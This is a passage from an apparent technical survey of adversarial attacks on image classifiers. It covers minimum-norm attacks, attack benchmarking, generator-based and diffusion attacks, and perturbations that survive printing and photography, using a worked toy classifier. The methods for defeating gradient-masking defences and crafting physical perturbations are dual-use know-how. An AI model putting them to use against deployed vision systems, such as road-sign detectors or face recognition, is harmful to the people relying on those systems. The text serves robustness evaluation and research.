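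On ImageNet images, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack produced an average perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. However, they reported that their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. When they compared loss functions, they ran up to 20 values of λ with 10,000 steps each. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is a minor obstacle for an attacker but a serious one for a developer who wants to test thousands of images.

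### Why ℓ∞ is usually a constraint and ℓ2 a penalty

The squared ℓ2 norm works well inside a weighted sum because its slope for each entry of the perturbation is twice that entry. It therefore pulls every changed pixel back towards its clean value, and pulls hardest on the pixels that have changed most.

The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. For δ = (−0.12, 0.16), it penalises the change to x₂ and has zero slope for x₁. Gradient descent would shrink the change to x₂ while the attack loss enlarged the change to x₁, until the change to x₁ became larger and the penalty switched to it. Carlini and Wagner observed that the search can alternate like this with almost no progress. Their ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all changes fall below it.

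The ℓ∞ norm doesn't cause this trouble as a constraint, because the attacker can project onto the allowed region by clipping each entry separately, so FGSM and PGD are natural ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2 norm is convenient in both roles. Projection only requires shortening δ, and PGD users often set an ℓ2 budget.

Projection is more complicated under the ℓ1 norm, but Frank–Wolfe methods avoid it. At each step they find the point in the allowed region where the linear approximation of the loss is highest, and move part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed points is also allowed, so the search never leaves the region. For an ℓ1 budget, the best point under the approximation uses the entire budget on the input with the steepest slope. In the example with a budget of 0.3, that means raising x₂ to 0.8, which gives B a logit of 0.2.

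*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that advanced versions of Frank-Wolfe substantially improve on the basic method, especially under ℓ1 constraints. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses an adaptive version that works for any ℓp norm with p above 1 and keeps pixel values in range. This lets an attacker use norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2, which standard APGD does not handle.

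### Adjusting the radius during the search: DDN, FMN and APGDmin

Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the slow search over λ by changing the budget as they run. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) does this for ℓ2. It uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the length of the perturbation separately. It shrinks the radius slightly if the current point fools the model and increases it otherwise. In the example, a search along B's slope succeeds at every radius above 0.2 and fails below it, so the radius settles around 0.2.

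The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends this idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It stores the smallest successful perturbation found so far and shrinks the radius towards that size after each success.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same idea to APGD. Its method, APGDmin, keeps the projected gradient steps but adapts the radius for each image, so one run replaces a series of APGD runs at different budgets. It first estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the classes by the size of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ budget, that size is the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 7 for B in the example. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the Euclidean length, which is 5. With a gap of 1, the estimates are 1/7 and 0.2, both exact here. In a deep network, the estimate is only a starting point.

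### Changing as few inputs as possible: σ-zero

Minimising the ℓ0 norm requires different methods because the norm counts changed entries, and a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent. In the example, changing one input is enough, since raising x₂ above 0.75 makes B the answer. With thousands of pixels, the attacker can't try every combination of pixels to change.

JSMA, an early attack by Papernot and colleagues, starts with no changed pixels and adds the ones that most help the target class. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their ℓ2 attack on the whole image, froze the pixel that contributed least, and repeated this until the attack failed. On MNIST with randomly chosen targets, this method changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two JSMA versions changed 45.

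The 2024 σ-zero attack replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation. A change of size d counts as d²/(d² + σ), for a small positive σ. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.26 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so gradient descent can remove the small changes gradually. The attack also resets changes below a threshold to zero, and raises or lowers that threshold depending on whether the current image fools the model.

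Cinà and colleagues compared attacks in AttackBench, where a score of 100% would mean that no tested attack found a smaller perturbation for any image. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4%, FMN came second with 85.3%, and an ℓ0 version of PGD scored 66.7%. On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8% and the same PGD version scored 39.2%. Scionis and colleagues later built combinations of attacks, and σ-zero used 3,200 of the 4,000 model passes in their smallest ℓ0 combination.

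### How an attack can fail when an adversarial example exists

A gradient can vanish without any change in the model's decisions. Multiplying all three logits of the example classifier by 1,000 leaves the labels and boundaries unchanged, so the closest adversarial example is still 0.2 away in ℓ2. But B's logit at (0.5, 0.5) becomes −1,000, and its probability is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to follow from the clean input.

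Defensive distillation had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Its training procedure made the logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits this large, the gradients of the probabilities rounded to zero, so L-BFGS and DeepFool failed. The logit-based attack succeeded on every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than on the undefended network. L-BFGS also worked again when the logits were divided by a constant before the softmax, but FGSM did not, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

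The size of a logit difference still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR). It divides the gap between the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the example this ratio is 1/3.9, or 0.26, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it unchanged.

The choice of loss made more difference in their tests than the choice between PGD and APGD:

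| Loss | Robust accuracy, best PGD setting | Robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference (C&W) | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

These are averages over the 43 defended models, and lower figures mean a stronger attack. Replacing cross-entropy with either alternative lowers the measured robustness by at least four points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by at most two. The averages don't show how badly the logit difference fails on some models, where it was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR. It was never more than 5 points better on any model.

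Gradients can also be present but unreliable. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding them for guessing labels correctly. Under PGD, a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 56% accuracy, while an ordinary one kept 5%. Successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the similarity was low and fell to about −0.2, so a step could partly undo the one before it.

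Most of this apparent robustness arose because PGD failed to find harmful perturbations that existed. Zou and colleagues also tested the reward-trained network on perturbed images that PGD had computed for the ordinary network, and its accuracy fell to 8.3%, compared with 48.8% on PGD images computed for reward-trained networks. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, at 16.7% and 15.4%. The PGD tests used an ℓ2 budget of 7, which is very large for CIFAR-10, where Scionis and colleagues use 0.5 as the reference. Zou and colleagues report that the gap also appeared at smaller budgets, down to 0.25.

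An attack can also stop too soon. If a PGD search on the example classifier takes steps of 0.02 from the clean input, seven steps leave B's logit at −0.02, and the eighth changes the answer. An evaluator who stopped after seven would record the input as robust even with a budget of 0.2. If the search has settled in the wrong corner, more steps don't help, and it has to be restarted from a different point.

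Such failures have affected many published results. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

### AttackBench: comparing attacks under one budget

Papers that introduce an attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but the models and the amount of computation differ. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares 20 attacks in 102 implementations under the same conditions. It tests them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers, some of them with defences. The paper reports more than 800 configurations, although the experiments it lists add up to 650.

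AttackBench allowed each implementation a combined total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It recorded the best adversarial example from the whole run because some implementations return the last one. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε had to divide their passes among up to ten values of ε, first doubling or halving it and then narrowing the search to find the smallest value that worked.

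The optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result from any tested attack. Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image and use these to plot a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. They then compare the area under this curve with the area under a single attack's curve.

The smallest perturbations for the five inputs in the first section were 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.20, and the area under their curve equals their average, 0.068. If a second attack finds 0.05 and 0.10 instead of 0.04 and 0.07, its average is 0.076. An attack that found nothing up to 0.20 would have an area of 0.20. The second attack's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves, (0.20 − 0.076) / (0.20 − 0.068), or about 94%.

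The leading attacks differ by norm:

| Norm | First on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | First on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for ℓ1, 90.9% | APGD for ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | targeted APGD |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the relative weight of distance and loss during the search. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes as targets and keeps the best result.

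APGD is meant for fixed budgets but does well in three of the four norms, so the two families differ less in practice than in their formulas. They can still differ in speed. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN matched APGD's score in 278 seconds, while APGD took 709. FGSM needed only 8 seconds in ℓ∞ but scored 63%, and the lowest-ranked DeepFool implementation in that norm scored 47%.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so the size of the gradient does not determine the size of the step. None of them uses a fixed step size. These features would have helped against some of the failures described above, such as gradients that are small but not zero.

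The scores depend on the test conditions. Cinà and colleagues used each implementation's default settings, which disadvantages attacks that need tuning. They had to shorten most C&W implementations, which by default run 10,000 steps for each of several weights. The ℓ∞ version of C&W scored 62.5%, partly because of the limit on passes. A score near 100% shows only that no other tested attack did much better.

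Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. For APGD with ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version 97%. Cinà and colleagues noted that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss.

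They also found programming errors. One library's DeepFool crashed when an image's label equalled the number of classes, and another library's FMN crashed during the ℓ0 projection step. An unsuitable default is harder to notice than a crash because it produces a plausible robust accuracy with no warning. A paper that reports robustness against "APGD" therefore needs to name the implementation, the loss, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

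## What changes when a trained generator makes the perturbation?

A trained generator makes each new perturbation much cheaper for the attacker, but the perturbation is often weaker than one from a separate search.

### How a generator learns to attack

The generator g can output either the whole altered input, x′ = g(x), or only the perturbation, so that x′ = x + g(x). In the second form, with a fixed budget, the attacker finds the generator's weights θ by solving:

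minimise over θ:  the average of L(x + g(x)) over the training inputs,  subject to  ‖g(x)‖ ≤ ε

L is the attack loss, as before. In each training step, a batch of inputs passes through the generator and then through the victim, the model under attack. Backpropagation through the victim gives the gradient of L with respect to the altered input. PGD would use this gradient to change the input directly, but here backpropagation continues through the generator to update θ, while the victim's weights stay frozen.

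The attacker needs the victim's gradients only while training the generator. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, called this "semi-whitebox" because the finished generator works without any access to the victim. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, an attack on time-series classifiers, instead describe the problem they solve as black-box, although they acknowledge that training their generator requires white-box access.

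Learning-based attacks also need a lot of training data to work well, whereas PGD can start from a single input, as Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*.

### A generator for the two-input classifier

Suppose the attacker wants to make the example classifier mislabel two inputs, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3). The logits at the second input are 0, −1.5 and −1.0, so the classifier again predicts A. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.2.

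No single perturbation fools the classifier on both inputs, because the first requires raising x₂ by more than 0.1 and the second requires lowering it. Within the budget, the first input can be misclassified only as B, since C's logit stays at −0.5 or lower, and the second only as C, since B's logit never gets above −0.1.

A generator can read x₂ and choose the direction accordingly. This one has a single tanh unit:

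g(x) = ( −0.2,  0.2 · tanh(50(x₂ − 0.4)) )

The tanh keeps the output within the budget, and the attack succeeds on both inputs. For the first input, the generator outputs almost exactly (−0.2, +0.2), which raises B's logit to 0.4. For the second, it outputs (−0.2, −0.2), which raises C's logit to 2.4.

The same generator fails at (0.45, 0.4), halfway between the two inputs. It outputs (−0.2, 0) and the answer stays A, although (−0.2, +0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2) would both have changed it. FGSM computes the gradient at that point and finds (−0.2, +0.2). The best perturbation jumps from one corner of the budget to another somewhere between the two inputs, but a smooth generator has to pass through weaker perturbations. Replacing 50 with a larger number narrows the range of inputs that get these weaker perturbations but doesn't remove it.

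### Redrawing the image: Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, took the idea of a trained attacker from artistic style transfer. Early style-transfer programs ran gradient descent on each photograph to repaint it in the style of a famous artist. Later ones trained a network to do the repainting in one pass, and Baluja and Fischer trained a network to generate adversarial examples in the same way.

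Their loss is a weighted sum, like those of Szegedy's attack and C&W. One term, weighted by β, measures the distance between the clean and altered images. The other compares the victim's output on the altered image with a "reranked" version of its output on the clean one. To rerank the output, they set the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescale all the values to add up to one. In the two-input example with C as the target, the clean probabilities of 72%, 26.5% and 1.5% become 35%, 13% and 52%. The generator therefore has to make the victim rank C first but can leave A and B in their original order, which should require a smaller change to the image. Reranking uses only the victim's outputs, so the training images don't need labels.

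On handwritten digits, Baluja and Fischer trained a separate generator for each target digit and tried three generator designs. With β = 0.01, the generators achieved their targets for 62% to 69% of images, depending on the design. With β = 0.001, the range rose to 89% to 96%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer trained 20 generators against an Inception ResNet v2 network, each with one of four target classes, and tested them on 1,000 images. Generators that redrew the whole image succeeded on 57% to 92% of the images. Those that output only a perturbation succeeded on 43% to 86% for three of the classes and on almost none for the fourth, "volcano", even though they had used that class to tune their training settings.

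The perturbation generators also learned to add nearly the same pattern to every image, such as a faint part of a football in the lower left corner. The generators that redrew the whole image adapted their changes to each one. One darkened the lines on the tarmac around a space shuttle, and the victim model labelled the picture "zebra".

### A hard limit on size: Generative Adversarial Perturbations

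Baluja and Fischer's penalty on distance does not guarantee a small perturbation. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, criticised this and made the budget a constraint. They multiply the generator's output by

min( 1, ε / ‖g(x)‖ )

which shrinks the perturbation only if it is too large. If a generator outputs (−0.3, 0.4) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.2, the factor is one half and the perturbation becomes (−0.15, 0.2). Rescaling keeps the direction but can leave part of the budget unused. Clipping each entry separately, as PGD does, would give (−0.2, 0.2).

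The generator is an image-to-image network, in most experiments a ResNet design previously used for tasks like turning photographs into paintings. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues trained it either to raise the victim model's cross-entropy on the true class or to push the model's prediction towards its least likely class. The two losses worked about equally well.

They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

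| Victim | Budget 7/255 | Budget 10/255 | Budget 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

These are high rates for a single run of a generator. However, Poursaeed and colleagues compare these image-dependent attacks with C&W only on speed, so the results don't show how many of the remaining images a separate search would have succeeded on at the same budget.

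### Adding a discriminator: AdvGAN

A norm is a poor measure of whether an image looks natural, so Xiao and colleagues trained a network to judge this. Their attack, AdvGAN, is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator competes with a discriminator that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator minimises three terms:

L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is the C&W logit loss on the victim model. L_GAN is low when the discriminator classifies altered images as real. L_hinge is zero while the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is below a chosen bound, and grows with any excess. The weights α and β set the balance among the three losses.

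The discriminator raised the success rate as well as the realism. On handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack trained with the full loss succeeded on 98.3% of images. The rate was 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with only the attack loss and a plain ℓ2 penalty, a combination much like Baluja and Fischer's loss. Poursaeed and colleagues had also tried adding a discriminative loss, but it made their results worse. Whether a discriminator helps therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

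To test realism, Xiao and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of ImageNet-style images, one original and one altered. Participants chose the altered image as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The perturbations in this test were very small, at most 0.01 per pixel, so the limit on their size may explain the result as much as the discriminator does.

AdvGAN also did well on a public challenge to attack a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist PGD. The classifier kept 93.66% accuracy under PGD, 91.69% under an optimisation-based attack in the style of C&W, and 88.93% under AdvGAN. A separate search for each input could also find any perturbation that a generator outputs within the budget, so a perfect search can never do worse than a generator. The gap of almost five points between PGD and AdvGAN therefore means that the PGD runs missed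 some adversarial examples.

The tests behind AdvGAN's claim to beat defences are even weaker evidence of white-box strength. Xiao and colleagues computed the perturbations for undefended models and then tried them on defended versions. On digits, AdvGAN fooled the defended classifiers between 5.6% and 18.7% of the time. It usually beat FGSM and C&W, but none of the three attacks used the defended models' gradients.

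### When training pays off

An iterative attack with T steps needs T forward and T backward passes through the victim for every input, as *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) sets out. A trained generator needs one forward pass through itself and none through the victim. Xiao and colleagues report the time to produce 1,000 adversarial examples:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 examples |
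|---|---|
| AdvGAN, after training | under 0.01 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds |
| C&W-style optimisation | over 3 hours |

Poursaeed and colleagues similarly report that their generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image against Inception-v3, while C&W can take several minutes.

C&W is an unusually slow attack to compare against. If each PGD step took as long as FGSM's single step, 100 steps of PGD would take about 6 seconds for the same 1,000 images. That is still hundreds of times slower than the generator, but much faster than C&W's three hours.

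These times also exclude training. Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet generator for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, so 128,000 altered images passed forwards and backwards through the victim. PGD with 100 steps would use the same number of passes on 1,280 images. On this rough count, PGD takes less computation than the generator for a test set of 1,000 images, but much more for the full validation set of 50,000. The count understates the generator's total because it excludes the generator's own computation and the trial runs needed to tune it. It also covers only one target class, since each of these generators could aim at only one.

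Baluja and Fischer note that a generator is faster than FGSM only if it is not much larger than the model it attacks. In attacks on semantic segmentation, where the attacked model labels every pixel of a street scene, Poursaeed's generators took 133 or 336 milliseconds per image.

A change to the victim can also make a generator much less effective. One of Baluja and Fischer's digit generators succeeded on 82.5% of images against the network it had trained on, but on only 15.7% against a network with the same architecture and different initial weights. A developer who retrains a model would probably have to retrain the generator before testing again, whereas PGD can use the new weights directly. This complicates adversarial training, in which the victim's weights keep changing as it learns from adversarial examples. Baluja and Fischer suggested replacing each generator when it stops producing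 successful examples.

### Generators in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, Baronov and colleagues compared a generator directly with a gradient attack. They attacked recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, each trained on three two-class time-series datasets. During training, GENADA uses tanh to keep the perturbation within the budget, as in the example above. After training, it replaces tanh with the sign function, so every entry uses the full budget. In the two-input example, this would remove the weak band except at exactly x₂ = 0.4.

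The basic iterative method, with ten steps, had the higher fooling rate in six of the nine combinations of data and victim. On average across all nine, it fooled the victim on 80% of the series, compared with 71% for GENADA and 48% for FGSM. A version of GENADA that runs the generator repeatedly, with a small part of the budget each time, averaged 74%. The comparison favours the generators, because each of their figures is the best result from several generator architectures. Baronov and colleagues report that both versions of GENADA were the fastest attacks once trained.

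In one of the nine cases, a generator was useful for more than its speed. On power-consumption data with a recurrent victim network, FGSM fooled 36% of predictions and the ten-step attack only 11%. More steps should not make an attack weaker, which suggests that the ten-step search was failing. The repeated generator fooled 67% on the same network, so the search had missed many adversarial examples.

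Baronov and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on how much loss a generator sacrifices on average, compared with the best perturbation for each input:

average shortfall ≤ (K/2) · η² + γ² / (2μ)

Here η is how far the best available generator's outputs are from the best perturbations, and K measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. The second term accounts for incomplete training. In it, γ is the size of the remaining training gradient, and μ is a constant that describes how reliably a small gradient indicates a nearly optimal generator.

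The first term is too small for a generator with a fixed error. The best perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising, so a generator that falls short reduces the loss by an amount proportional to η, which the proof leaves out. In the two-input example, B's logit is a straight-line function, so if the attacker uses it as the loss, K and the first term are both zero. Yet a generator that outputs (−0.15, 0.15) at (0.5, 0.5) instead of (−0.2, 0.2) lowers B's logit from 0.4 to 0.05. The bound also assumes that some generator can approximate the best perturbation as closely as desired at every input. A continuous generator can't do this where the best perturbation jumps, as it does between the two example inputs.

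Another version of GENADA learns from an optimisation-based attack. The attacker runs the basic iterative method once on the training set, stores the perturbations, and trains a generator to reproduce them. After that first run, training doesn't involve the victim. Baronov and colleagues argue that the generator can fool more inputs than the original attack only if it copies the perturbations imperfectly, and one of their generators did fool more on two of the three victims for one dataset.

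Other recent work tries to make a single generator serve many targets. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) give the generator a second image as an example of the target class. They trained it with 200 ImageNet classes as targets and tested it on the other 800, with a budget of 16/255. Against the VGG-19 network used in training, it made the network predict the chosen class 62.9% of the time, compared with 43.3% for an earlier generator that also takes a target image and 3.7% for one that takes a text description. These results show how hard unseen targets are for a generator. PGD doesn't have this problem, because the attacker can put any of the victim's classes into the loss. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their method only with other generators.

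### Universal perturbations

As *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes it, the original method for making a universal perturbation goes through a set of training images, accumulates DeepFool's perturbations into a single δ for all of them, and rescales the total to keep it within the budget. The method uses no generator, but once an attacker has computed δ, they can add it to each new input without another search.

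Sharing one perturbation across inputs usually requires a larger budget. In the two-input example, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools the classifier on both inputs is just over 0.214, and it makes the classifier label both as B. Perturbed separately, the inputs need only 0.143 and 0.059. With thousands of images, the shared perturbation has to work on many more inputs, and *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) notes that the original method's success depends on how many training images the attacker uses.

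A generator can also produce universal perturbations. Poursaeed and colleagues fed theirs a fixed random pattern instead of an image. At a budget of 10/255, the generator fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images and VGG-19 on 80.1%, compared with 78.8% and 77.8% for the original method. Under an ℓ2 budget, it was about ten points better on VGG-19 but nine points worse on ResNet-152.

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) used a similar design but included the perturbation's size in the loss, whereas Poursaeed's group rescaled the output.

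Comparing the image-dependent generators with the universal patterns shows how well the generators use their input. On Inception-v3, reading the image raised the fooling rate from 82.7% to 98.3% at the same perturbation budget. For targeted attacks on that network, it raised the average success rate over ten classes from 52.0% to 89.1%. On VGG-16, however, the image-dependent generator fooled the network on 80.8% of images, three percentage points less than the universal pattern. An image-dependent generator could output the universal pattern for every image, so the shortfall comes from training rather than design. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation generators had the same weakness to a greater degree.

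Universal perturbations fit neither the optimisation-based nor the learning-based category. The attacker can compute one without a generator network, but the computation resembles that of a learning-based attack because the attacker searches once over a dataset, as in training a generator. A universal perturbation is in effect the simplest possible generator, with the same output for every input. Even when a network produces the perturbation, the attacker can discard the network afterwards and keep the single pattern. Wu and colleagues handle these cases by separately distinguishing sample-specific from sample-agnostic perturbations.

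### Diffusion attacks that search for each image

Many recent attacks use an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, but still run a new search for every image. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. It works on a compressed description of the image, called a latent code, which a decoder turns into pixels. Its developers trained it on ordinary images without reference to the victim model.

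In one such attack, DiffAttack, the attacker changes the latent code until the victim model misclassifies the resulting image. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing how people judge adversarial images, DiffAttack has no norm budget and instead uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the image's structure. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) guides denoising towards an error, but only in the last ten steps, to save time and protect image quality.

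In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) use only the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, without the denoising. They encode the clean image, then take 150 gradient steps on the latent code to raise the victim's loss. At each step they average the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies. Every ten steps they smooth the change to the code, which prevents small artefacts from building up.

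This attack succeeded on 100% of images against each of the three networks whose gradients it used. GI-FGSM, which changes pixels directly, reached between 99.5% and 100% on the same networks, and DiffAttack between 89% and 97%. Searching in latent space therefore brought almost no gain in white-box success. The search is meant to produce smoother changes that also fool other models. Shaar and colleagues penalise changes above 16/255 but don't clip them, so the budgets are not strictly equal.

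The latent search also takes a lot of computation. With 150 steps and four copies per step, each image requires 600 forward and backward passes through the victim and 150 through the decoder. The attack uses a pretrained generator but lacks AdvGAN's speed, so it belongs with PGD and C&W among the optimisation attacks.

Conversely, an attacker can train a generator and use it for only one image. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) normally trains a generator to make one universal perturbation, but has a variant that adjusts the generator's weights separately for each image. This variant is optimisation-based because the generator only parameterises δ for that image.

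| Attack | What the attacker optimises | How often | Work for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | the perturbation | for each image | many passes through the victim |
| Latent Transfer Attack | a latent code | for each image | 600 passes through the victim |
| Generator adjusted to one image | the generator's weights | for each image | a new training run |
| AdvGAN | the generator's weights | once | one run of the generator |
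| Universal perturbation | one shared perturbation | once | one addition |

Whether an attack uses a generative model is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Guo and colleagues list diffusion models among the tools of generative attacks, so in their scheme DiffAttack uses a generative tool but follows an optimisation-based procedure. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) divides generative attacks into those that work in the latent space, such as DiffAttack, and those that sample images directly from an adversarial distribution.

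## What must a perturbation survive in the physical world?

A physical attack converts the perturbation from numbers into a real object or pattern of light, and a sensor then converts it back into numbers. Both conversions distort it. Attackers compensate by choosing colours and patterns that are likely to survive and by optimising over many possible views of the same object.

### The two conversions

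The first conversion is usually printing, and printers are inaccurate. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed a perturbation, scanned it and found an average error of 22.9 brightness levels out of 255 compared with the original. Their digital attacks on face-recognition networks had succeeded every time with an average change of only 1.7 levels per pixel, so printing errors would have obscured those perturbations.

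Colour errors can also vary from print to print. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found this with commercial 3D printing, so correcting the colours once would not have been enough. The material matters too. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues attached paper signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them. The detector had to be closer to recognise even the unaltered paper signs than to recognise the real sign, which was larger, sharper and more reflective.

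Some attackers use light instead of ink. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, list attacks with laser beams, shadows, reflected light and neon beams, and note that such attacks typically need controlled or dim lighting. Light also restricts the direction of the change, because a projector can only brighten a surface and a shadow can only darken it. In the two-input example, the smallest digital perturbation that causes an error lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by just over 0.143 each. A projector can't lower x₁, so it has to raise x₂ by just over 0.25 to reach B. With a shadow, the smallest change that causes an error darkens both inputs by about 0.23 and leads to C.

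In the second conversion, distance determines how many pixels the object fills, and the viewing angle skews its shape. Lighting changes its brightness, the lens blurs it, the sensor adds noise, and file compression discards fine detail. Kurakin and colleagues simulated several of these effects separately on 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16 levels. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the errors from FGSM and the basic iterative method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more errors, including up to 80% or 90% of those from iterative attacks.

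An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for this purpose and presents it as a way to avoid tampering with every object the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

### A random capture in the two-input example

Suppose that printing and photography together multiply the perturbation by a random factor s, which is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1. The attacker chooses δ = (−ε, +ε), and the model receives (−sε, +sε). B's logit is then

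7sε − 1

and the attack succeeds if this is positive. With ε = 0.2, the attack always works digitally, where s is 1. After capture it works only if s is above 5/7, which happens 4 times in 7.

To succeed every time, the attacker must allow for the worst capture, where s is 0.5. ε must then be just over 2/7, or 0.286, which is twice the digital minimum of 1/7. An attacker who accepts some failures can use a smaller perturbation, so the size of a physical perturbation is only clearly meaningful alongside a success rate and a range of conditions.

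### Photographed prints

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested how many digital perturbations survive printing and photography when the attacks make no allowance for either. They printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, then photographed the pages in normal indoor light, holding a phone roughly straight above them. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the individual pictures. The Inception v3 network that the attacks had used then classified these pictures.

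Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly again after the conversions. They tested 102 randomly chosen images for each attack and budget. They also tested preselected images, which the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when altered. The results for a budget of 16 levels were:

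| Attack | Accuracy on digital images | Accuracy on photos | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class method | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class method is a targeted version of the basic iterative method that aims at the class with the lowest probability. It was by far the strongest of the three attacks on digital images but the weakest on photos. FGSM, the crudest, was almost as effective on photos as on digital images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which conversion to photos destroys more easily.

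Preselection raised the destruction rate for both iterative methods, although it was meant to help the attacker. High confidence on the digital image is therefore a poor sign that a perturbation will survive printing. Smaller perturbations also survived less often. With a budget of 2 levels, the destruction rate on random images was 61% for FGSM and 82% for the least-likely-class method.

### Why physical perturbations are usually visible

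Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that a physical perturbation must be strong enough for the camera to register. They also point out that someone tampering with a road sign can't alter the sky behind it, whereas digital attacks usually spread changes over the whole image. The attacker therefore has fewer pixels to work with and has to change each of them more.

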